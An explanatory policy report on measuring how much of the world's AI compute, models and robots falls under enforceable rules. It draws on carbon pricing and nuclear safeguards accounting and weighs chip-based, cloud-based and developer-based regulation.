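# Governance coverage of AI capacity: how much compute, how many models and how many robots enforceable rules can reach

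## What governance coverage means and how it could be measured

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and technical checks through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governance coverage is the share of the world's strategically important AI capacity that falls under rules an outsider can check and an authority can enforce. That capacity consists of computing chips, the data centres that house them, trained models and industrial robots. No official body appears to publish a coverage figure for any of the four, so anyone who wants one must first decide what to count.

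### Chips, data centres, models and robots

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs that skilled people combine to make an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the system's structure and how it learns. Compute is the processing power that runs the algorithms over the data, and most of it now comes from specialised chips. Much of the discussion of coverage starts with hardware because chips are physical objects that have to be made, sold and installed, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

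Developers train an AI model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A developer can run many copies of one model at once.

The amount of computation that goes into training is a total, and researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The sum is simple enough:

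training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, run at 40% of that peak for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Some laws set a training compute threshold, a total number of FLOP above which duties apply to a model or its developer.

A stock of chips needs a different unit because chips differ in speed. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion compares only arithmetic speed, so two stocks with the same H100e may differ in memory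 or in the links between chips.

Data centres supply the chips with power, cooling and connections, and a large training run may need thousands of chips working together. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

Industrial robots are the least closely connected to AI development. They are programmable machines, typically arms, that weld, assemble and move things in factories, and many repeat a fixed routine without using AI. They still belong in the count because AI systems can increasingly direct them and because factories use automated equipment to make the electronics on which AI runs. Robots need a separate coverage figure because they contribute nothing to a training run and can't be converted into H100e.

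### Four levels of coverage

Coverage is a fraction, covered capacity divided by total capacity. The trouble begins with the word "covered", which can mean anything from "the ministry has heard of it" to "a court can shut it down". The four levels below are a device of this text and not an established standard:

- Visible: an authority knows that the capacity exists.
- Bound: a legal duty applies to it.
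- Auditable: an outsider can test whether the holder complies.
- Enforceable: an authority can sanction a breach.

Sastry and colleagues draw a similar distinction, treating visibility and enforcement as separate capacities that control over compute could strengthen. The levels here are cumulative, so capacity counts at one level only if it also meets the levels before it. This is partly a convention. A smuggled chip may well be subject to an export law even though no official knows where it is, but calling it "bound" would overstate the law's reach in practice.

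Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute. Its government knows of 90, legal duties apply to 60 of those, inspectors can test compliance for 20, and the authorities could impose a real penalty on the holders of 15. Officials could honestly report coverage as 90% or 15%, depending on whether they count the compute they know about or the compute whose holders they could penalize.

The drops between the levels are more informative than either headline figure because each has its own remedy. The 10 invisible units need to be detected. Another 30 are visible but unbound, which a legislature could address. The largest drop, 40 units, is between bound and auditable, and a new statute would do little to reduce it without inspectors, access rights and methods of checking. Five more units are auditable but cannot be sanctioned, perhaps because their owner is in another jurisdiction.

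The example assumes that the total of 100 units is known. A real government with 90 units on its register cannot tell from the register how many are missing. If the true total were 130, visible coverage would be 69% rather than 90%, and enforceable coverage would be under 12% rather than 15%, even though the government had done nothing differently. A coverage figure therefore needs an estimate of the total that does not depend on the register, along with a range of error. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership this way, using statistical models built from vendors' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and reports a median with a 5th and a 95th percentile. However, its figure for Chinese owners leaves out smuggled chips, and a significant minority of the world total is in a category called "Other".

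### What goes in the denominator

As another invented example, suppose a law applies only to three large AI developers. Together they use 300,000 of the world's 1 million H100e and have built 6 of its 200 notable models. The law therefore applies to developers that use 30% of the compute and have built 3% of the notable models.

| Denominator | Total | Bound by the law | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
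| Installed compute | 1,000,000 H100e | 300,000 | 30% |
| Compute used by frontier developers | 400,000 H100e | 300,000 | 75% |
| Models | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Industrial robots | 5,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

All four answers are correct. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The relevant figure is 75% if the worry is the next very powerful model, and 30% if it is everything that AI chips could be made to do. The 3% is the least useful figure, because a model that a university group trained on a few dozen chips counts as much as one that occupied a giant data centre for months.

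Counting models equally goes wrong whenever a few of them use most of the compute. Imagine 100 models, of which 5 account for 90% of all the compute. A rule on those 5 has coverage of 5% by number and 90% by compute. A rule on the other 95, which misses every large system, scores 95% by number. In general terms, each item i gets a weight w, and coverage at level L is:

coverage(L) = sum of w over the items that meet level L ÷ sum of w over all items

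Setting every w to 1 gives a head count. Setting w to the item's H100e, or to the FLOP used to train it, gives a compute-weighted share.

For most purposes, weighting systems by compute is better than counting them equally, but compute is still a proxy for what people care about. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models with low compute needs could have dangerous capabilities. A compute-weighted figure would barely change if such a model escaped every rule. They also recommend that controls exclude small-scale compute, mainly to protect privacy and spare ordinary users. That policy is sensible, but statisticians may be tempted to exclude small holdings from the denominator too, which would raise the coverage figure. Anyone publishing a figure should state whether it measures the share of all compute or only of compute above some size.

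The table's line for "compute used by frontier developers" would be hard to fill in with real data, because the companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud providers, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the provider. The hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, own most of the world's AI compute. They split it between renting to customers, their own AI laboratories, and products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI calls the relative size of those uses "quite unclear".

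Renting also creates a risk of double counting. If a rule on owners covers 60% of compute and a rule on developers covers 40%, together they may cover between 60% and 100%, depending on how much of it falls under both.

"Installed" chips can mean chips that have been sold, delivered or put to work. Epoch AI's totals mainly use the date when a vendor books its revenue, which is often when the chips reach a server assembler. Weeks or months may pass after delivery before a cluster runs. In a fast-growing market, there can therefore be noticeably more delivered chips than running ones, and a regulator who inspects running data centres will seem to cover a smaller share of delivered chips than of running chips.

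Counting sites is another option. An OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts major providers' cloud regions (hubs with hardware suited to AI) by location. This method has the advantage of needing only public data. It can show which economies have AI compute available on the public cloud, but it leaves out private training clusters, and the count alone does not show how much compute each region has.

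### Carbon pricing as a model

Climate policy already has an established coverage statistic. Each year the World Bank reports the share of global greenhouse gas emissions covered by carbon pricing, which charges emitters either through a tax or through an emissions trading system that requires them to hold permits. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the current share at just over 29%, under 87 policies. The title is generous, because the text gives one third as the share that pricing would reach if several large emerging economies carried through schemes now under development. A year earlier, the World Bank's *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025) described coverage as "over one quarter". The bank's overview page, *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026), gives the figure for the 2025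 edition as around 28%, so the change in wording reflects a rise of about one percentage point.

The choice of denominator matters here too. Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP* took its headline from the same 2025 edition, in which carbon pricing reached almost two thirds of the world economy but 28% of emissions. The two shares can differ because a country with a carbon price may still leave many of its emitters outside it. Coverage also differs by sector, and in that edition only the power sector had more than half of its emissions under a price.

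The World Bank reports the average carbon price, now nearly $21 a tonne, separately from coverage. This is useful because coverage and strength can move in opposite directions. As H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* recounts, revenue from carbon taxes fell 20% in 2025, largely because Canada dropped its federal fuel charge, while the bank's coverage figure rose. Researchers can also combine coverage and price into a single number. Our World in Data's *Carbon price vs. share of global CO₂ emissions covered* uses a series by Dolphin and Merkle (2024) that weights the price in each sector by that sector's share of emissions. A crude version with the World Bank's figures, assuming that the $21 is an average over covered tonnes, gives 0.29 × $21, or about $6 for each tonne emitted worldwide. The combined number is useful for comparisons over time,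 but it cannot distinguish a low price on all emissions from a high price on a small share of them.

The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing Dashboard* counts only "implemented" instruments, according to its method notes, so a planned law adds nothing to the headline share. But that share does not necessarily exclude emissions that are exempt, fall below a size threshold or are covered by free permits. The notes, which are based on 2023 prices, list no price for Mexico's trading scheme, which gave away all its permits in its pilot phase. India's planned scheme sets a performance benchmark for emitters but no cap on total emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries increasingly embracing carbon pricing to drive emission reduction, raise revenue*. In the terms used here, the headline share is closest to "bound", and it is not meant to measure how well anyone audits the emitters.

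An AI statistic could report reach separately from strength, as carbon pricing statistics do. Its coverage figure would count a duty to file an annual form the same as a duty to halt an unsafe training run, and readers would need a second column to tell them apart. The denominator, which for carbon pricing is total emissions, is harder to copy. The World Bank takes much of its emissions data from EDGAR, a global database independent of the pricing schemes, and tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent are defined so that they can be added. H100e is a rough counterpart to the tonne for AI compute, but the estimates depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the harm from a unit of compute varies enormously with what its user does.

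### Nuclear material accounting as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, a system known as safeguards. It is much closer than carbon pricing to the "auditable" level, since inspectors compare written records with physical stocks. The accounting unit is the material balance area, a place where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves and remains. At the end of each period, the IAEA's safeguards glossary prescribes this calculation:

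material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, which is what should be there according to the records. The closing stock is what people find. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result means there is a problem to investigate, even if it is only a clerical error. For loose material, such as powders and solutions, some difference is normal because measurement is never exact. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) for a plutonium reprocessing plant. At a hypothetical plant handling 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, that would be 50 kg, enough for several bombs.

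That margin has prompted a long-standing objection. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* revisits a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. The objection is fair, and it applies far more to bulk material than to items with serial numbers.

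The agency's results fall into steps much like the four levels. In 2025 it applied safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions for 179 of them, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news account of the agency's annual statement. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the number of states at 191, citing a video at an agency event. For 75 states, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 63 with the same agreements in force, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activity. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same two numbers. This works out to coverage of 94% of the 190 states if any conclusion counts, and 39% if the conclusion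 must extend to undeclared material.

The 11 states without a conclusion have capacity that is bound by rules but cannot be audited. Their safeguards agreements are in force, but with the original version of a protocol for states holding small quantities of nuclear material. According to the IAEA, that version suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify anything there.

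Counting states equally has the same defect as counting models equally. The United Kingdom counts as one of the 190, which hides how much coverage varies within it. The *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes accounting duties on every holder of civil nuclear material. These duties cover 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders, such as universities, many of which report under a lighter regime. The IAEA had designated four British facilities, on two sites, for its own inspections. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts these inspections under a voluntary agreement, and its military material is outside the civil regime.

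Auditing on this scale takes a lot of equipment and labour. Xinhua reports that the agency's work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, over 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 satellite images.

### What nuclear accounting offers AI

Chips suit this method better than plutonium does because they can be counted individually. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sends 2,000 away. Its records should then show 23,000. If inspectors find 22,700, the 300 missing chips count as a finding even before anyone knows whether they were stolen, resold or thrown out. The nuclear system also compares shippers' records with receivers' measurements, and a chip register could compare vendors' and buyers' records in the same way. Sastry and colleagues include an international AI chip registry among their options and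 discuss the analogy between compute and uranium in an appendix. The British practice of registering every holder, with lighter duties for small ones, would keep small stocks in the denominator without placing heavy duties on university laboratories.

Inspectors cannot find undeclared stock by accounting for declared stock. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s, and it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. An AI register would likewise miss chips that their owners never declared.

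A coverage figure for AI should also include a time limit for detection, since an audit that finds missing chips a year later may come after the training run they were used for. Similarly, in a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) cites a one-month goal for detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, the agency's benchmark amount.

A larger difference is that a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Enriched uranium is sensitive wherever it is, but the same cluster can serve a shopping site in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon without anyone moving a chip or breaking a seal. Even a perfect chip inventory would make only the hardware auditable, while a rule about training requires checking the computation. Robots raise the same difficulty, since an inventory gives their number but little information about the software that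 controls them.

Model weights fit the nuclear method worst. Material accounting works because removing a kilogram from a store reduces the stock. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the stock still matches the records even though the model now exists in two places. Measuring coverage of weights would require counting the people and organisations that hold copies, and there may be no complete list of them once a developer has published a model for download.

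## The case for reaching AI capacity through chips and data centres

Copied model weights are hard to trace, so supporters of hardware rules want governments to track the machines needed to train models instead. Sastry and colleagues argue in detail that compute is the only input to AI that is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and also has a very concentrated supply chain.

The case is also stronger for training than for deployment, because training takes a huge amount of equipment. Once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on a fairly small number of chips, and someone who stole it is unlikely to report using it. Some harms spread well beyond the place where the model runs, as when someone uses it to design a pathogen and shares the design. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on deployment, but they don't think those rules would be enough for the most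 severe risks.

### Why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs

The argument only works if powerful models need a lot of compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so it grew by a factor of less than 100 over the same period. Most of the remaining growth seems to have come from developers spending more and linking chips into larger clusters.

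Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite one with 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs planning permission, a power connection and a building that may cover several football fields. The owner could still conceal the building underground or inside another industrial site.

Chips are excludable because whoever has them can stop others from using them. They are also rivalrous because one person's use of a chip leaves less of it for others. Data and algorithms have neither property once someone publishes them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

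Compute is fairly simple to measure, since officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent is much harder to measure, because citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may monitor what scientists think about.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out, as follows:

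| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Trained models are rated "High" because few organisations can build one at the frontier. That helps a regulator only until a copy gets out, because anyone who has a copy can make another without the original supplier.

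### The supply chain and its narrowest stages

The argument depends largely on concentration in the supply chain, which lets a government reach thousands of buyers by regulating a few firms. The chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

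The machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung did the rest. Epoch AI still credits TSMC with the vast majority of 3- and 5-nanometre capacity. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce it.

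Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks. TSMC's process, known as CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes. TSMC essentially controls this stage too.

Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, but that market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI includes those chips and puts Nvidia at just over 60% of total AI compute. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70% of the AI chip market and cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments this year. A rule addressed only to Nvidia would therefore miss a growing part of the stock. TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and the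 hyperscalers' custom chips, so a rule applied at its fabs would cover both. Ownership is also concentrated, with five hyperscalers holding 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Packaging or memory may be a better place for a rule than fabs, however. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A duty at the packaging or memory stage would therefore fall almost entirely on AI chips, whereas a duty on every advanced chip would fall mostly on products unrelated to AI data centres. The government imposing it at either of those stages would also have very few companies to deal with. Memory accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components, and its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%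 in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A rule could let TSMC release a packaged AI chip only with a registered serial number, and only to a designer that agreed to report each sale. The designer would put the same duty in its contract with the server maker, which would pass it on to the cloud provider. Officials would not need to know the final buyers in advance. The United States already acts at two stages of the supply chain, restricting which chips companies may sell to China and pressing for limits on exports of ASML's machines.

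A rule like this applies only to new chips, but these would soon provide most of total AI computing capacity if it keeps growing as it has. Epoch AI finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, chips that existed when the rule began would be about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. Up to 91% could then have a registered first sale, minus whatever came from factories outside the scheme. Finding the chips after that sale is a separate problem.

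### What cloud providers could do

By the time a chip is running, a cloud provider often knows who is using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use these providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They give providers four roles:

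- **Securing.** The provider protects its buildings, hardware and networks so that intruders can't steal weights or disrupt important services.
- **Keeping records.** It stores information on who rented which chips and for how long. Providers already collect much of this for billing, and after an incident it could help investigators trace the responsible developer.
- **Verifying.** It checks customers' identities and tests what they say about their work. If a customer claims to be training several small models, the provider can check whether its chips' activity looks more like one large run.
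- **Enforcing.** It can slow a job, suspend an account, or refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

In governance coverage terms, records make rented compute visible, verification makes it auditable, and the power to cut off a customer helps make it enforceable. Legislators would still have to create the legal duty that makes it bound. Heim and colleagues describe these controls as more precise than an export ban, because a provider can stop one customer's job without interrupting others. They judge record keeping and account suspension highly feasible today. Providers cannot currently check exactly which data or code went into a run without looking at the customer's files.

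Customers could split a training run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, so Heim and colleagues want standardised reports that regulators can combine. They also insist that the rules cover a company's internal use of its own compute. That closes the legal gap, but it doesn't make the company a reliable source on its own conduct. When Google trains a model on its own chips, the provider and the developer are the same firm, so the provider is no longer comparable to a bank reporting a suspicious client. Even an independent provider has a reason to be lenient, because it earns money from every hour it rents out. Sastry and colleagues would therefore leave the decision on access to regulators and have the provider carry it out.

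In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports when they trained very capable models. President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, but notes that nobody tested the reports' accuracy against customers trying to deceive. That conclusion seems a little generous, because the order lasted 15 months and the identity-check rule was still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote.

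### What treaties would add

Heim and colleagues consider it essential that several countries adopt the rules, because a customer who dislikes one country's rules can rent chips in another. Ansari surveys several treaty proposals. Haydn Belfield would combine national rules with an international agency modelled on the IAEA, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led allied partnership for frontier AI. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with chip registries, licences that chips need to keep working, and caps on the FLOP that chips can perform.

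A chip registry would extend the duties described above across borders. In the version Sastry and colleagues discuss, producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger that auditors can check. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, and one idea is to use tiny physical irregularities in the chip that nobody can reproduce. A state that wanted to make unregistered "ghost chips" would first have to build an advanced chip factory, which is among the hardest tasks in manufacturing.

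Inspection would go further by testing what the chips had been doing. Ansari describes a method by Yonadav Shavit in which software on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short string that identifies the snapshot. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training. Both sides run the comparison on a computer cluster that they both trust. Researchers have yet to show that such a protocol can be both secure and efficient.

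A government with physical possession of its chips could tamper with them. Ansari argues that a treaty, like nuclear safeguards, only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, not make it impossible. Even a rich state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari worries more about a hidden weakness introduced during design or manufacturing, because it would be in every chip in the production run.

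The most ambitious idea is joint control, under which a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues compare this to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open them. They regard it as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases.

### How long the concentration may last

Ansari's main contribution is the point that the case for governing AI through chips has a time limit. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters on chips and proof of what a training run involved, are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A programme begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring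 2034. Over roughly the same period, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, above all through China's investment in its own industry, so governments could lose the leverage to require these mechanisms by the time they are ready.

Deployment may not take the full four years. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip carried the mechanism, about nine-tenths of the stock would have it after two years, though the mechanism would take just as long to develop.

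Ansari doesn't say when the window would close, and the evidence is mixed. One of Ansari's sources describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind" in key areas, while another reports Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. For coverage, the number of chips a country can make matters more than the quality of its best chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1% in 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. This suggests the window isn't closing fast, at least up to 2028. But the estimate depends on export controls that a later government could relax, and it ends several years before Ansari's mechanisms would be ready. Using the leverage may also weaken it. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls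 speed up the rival country's own innovation.

Controlling compute may become less effective even if chip manufacturing stays where it is. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on hardware spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance. On that view, hardware rules would still reach frontier models but would gradually stop reaching models with abilities that were once at the frontier.

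### Privacy, concentrated power and the limit to industrial scale

Critics object that monitoring computation could lead to surveillance of people, since so much of modern life runs on computers. Monitoring could also expose companies' secrets. A regulator's database of training runs would reveal to rivals and foreign spies how much it costs to copy a leading model, and Sastry and colleagues call it "a uniquely attractive target" for espionage.

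The objection about power is more basic. An official who decides who gets compute can also favour friends or silence opponents, and large companies may lobby for rules that keep smaller competitors out. A remote off-switch for chips would be very valuable to anyone who hacked it.

Sastry and colleagues accept these risks and propose to govern only industrial-scale compute. They estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for reporting a cluster at 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the chip speed Sastry and colleagues use. The order also singled out training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for one such run would cost at least $100 million, and the prices and speeds they list imply about $520 million. At either cost, a student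 or university laboratory would not cross the training threshold by accident.

This is a fairly convincing reply on privacy, provided that someone keeps adjusting the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, ordinary businesses will eventually cross a fixed threshold, but if regulators keep raising it, models once considered dangerous enough to report will no longer have to be reported. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. They also warn that the line between consumer and industrial hardware could blur if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

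A size threshold does much less to address concerns about power. It spares small users, but the few organisations above it hold the compute that matters most, and whoever enforces the rules would have authority over them. Within a country, judicial review, whistleblower protections and public reporting may keep that authority in check. Checking it between countries is harder. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any scheme that lets a foreign government switch them off. The IAEA has no such power over reactors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments before certain operations could go ahead. The threshold would do little to reassure a country worried about being cut off, because its national AI data centre is the kind of facility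 the rules would cover.

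## The case for rules on developers or on uses instead

Control over chips gives a government leverage, but it still has to decide what to demand. One school of thought would put duties on the few companies that develop frontier AI, whatever hardware they use. Another would regulate how people use AI and strengthen society's defences, because its supporters expect powerful models to spread whatever governments do. Legislators haven't settled the question either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules for frontier AI, finds that the rules broadly agree on methods, such as published safety plans and risk assessments, but diverge on what to govern.

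### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a law that would identify large AI developers and regulate their activities as a whole. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. Their sample legal text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could base the threshold on compute spending instead.

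Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to rules on models is that no definition of a model holds for long. Developers retrain models, combine them, and add software that lets them use tools. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, someone has to decide whether last month's model with slightly different weights counts as new. A definition that included every small adjustment would require a report for each one, while a looser definition could miss a change that made the system dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the systems it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those intervals, whether or not it called the result a new model.

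Training compute is a difficult trigger to use for similar reasons. Officials would have to decide whether to count compute used to generate synthetic training data, compute used in a run that failed and was restarted, and compute used to run a model that keeps learning after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, and a developer near the threshold would prefer the one that kept it below. A law could instead use dangerous capabilities as the trigger, but it would then apply first to the developers who tested for them most thoroughly.

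Some risks come from a company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a highly capable model that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker one that knows a lot, and the danger would come from using them together. It might also use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without releasing it. A rule about the company's security, staffing and internal use of models could address these risks, much of which a rule about the properties of individual models would miss.

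Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Much frontier AI is closer to banking, since the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, changes it often and watches for attacks. A proposal in Lawfare takes the financial model further, with a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because once the weights are public, the developer's later conduct has little effect on the copies other people hold.

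Parts of this approach have already reached Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained the most powerful models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a similar test from the AI company Anthropic, which would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Both are hybrids because the model must qualify as well as the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it brings back some of the difficulty of defining models.

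The House draft's safety provisions are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's prospects are unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

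### Developers that no list contains

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related firms as one. They also expect such splitting to be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier, which seems right for established firms.

New firms are harder to cover, because a start-up with nothing to sell would escape a test based only on revenue, however much it spent. A $1 billion spending test would cover a start-up that spent that much, and the words "plans to spend" could cover it before training began if it was honest about its plans. But a developer that got close to the frontier for $200 million, perhaps by training its model on the outputs of a better one, would fall below both limits. *The California Report on Frontier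 AI Policy* (2025) discusses other possible tests, including a model's number of commercial users and its results on tests of dangerous skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Tests like these would cover such a developer, but only after the model existed and someone had measured it.

Regulators may be unable to reach a foreign developer even when they know who it is. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some benchmarks, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of a CNBC report. An American law could impose duties on a company like Moonshot as a condition of doing business in the United States, but that leverage shrinks if the company publishes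 its weights and has few American assets or customers to lose. A state laboratory is the hardest to regulate because it may have no revenue and a secret budget, and the government that would have to punish it also runs it.

This gap is easy to miss in a coverage figure. Suppose ten organisations worldwide develop frontier AI, and a law applies to seven of them that account for 95% of the spending. The law covers 70% of developers and 95% of spending, but one of the other three could still publish a dangerous model.

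Proposals for dealing with developers who don't come forward mostly depend on hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, so that a developer who stayed outside would struggle to train a frontier model. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the resources companies buy to find those that are scaling up training, but warns that this works less well if progress stops depending on ever larger initial training runs. Developer rules therefore need some of the chip tracking that they seem to make unnecessary, at least to find these developers. Neither approach would do much about a state that makes its own chips.

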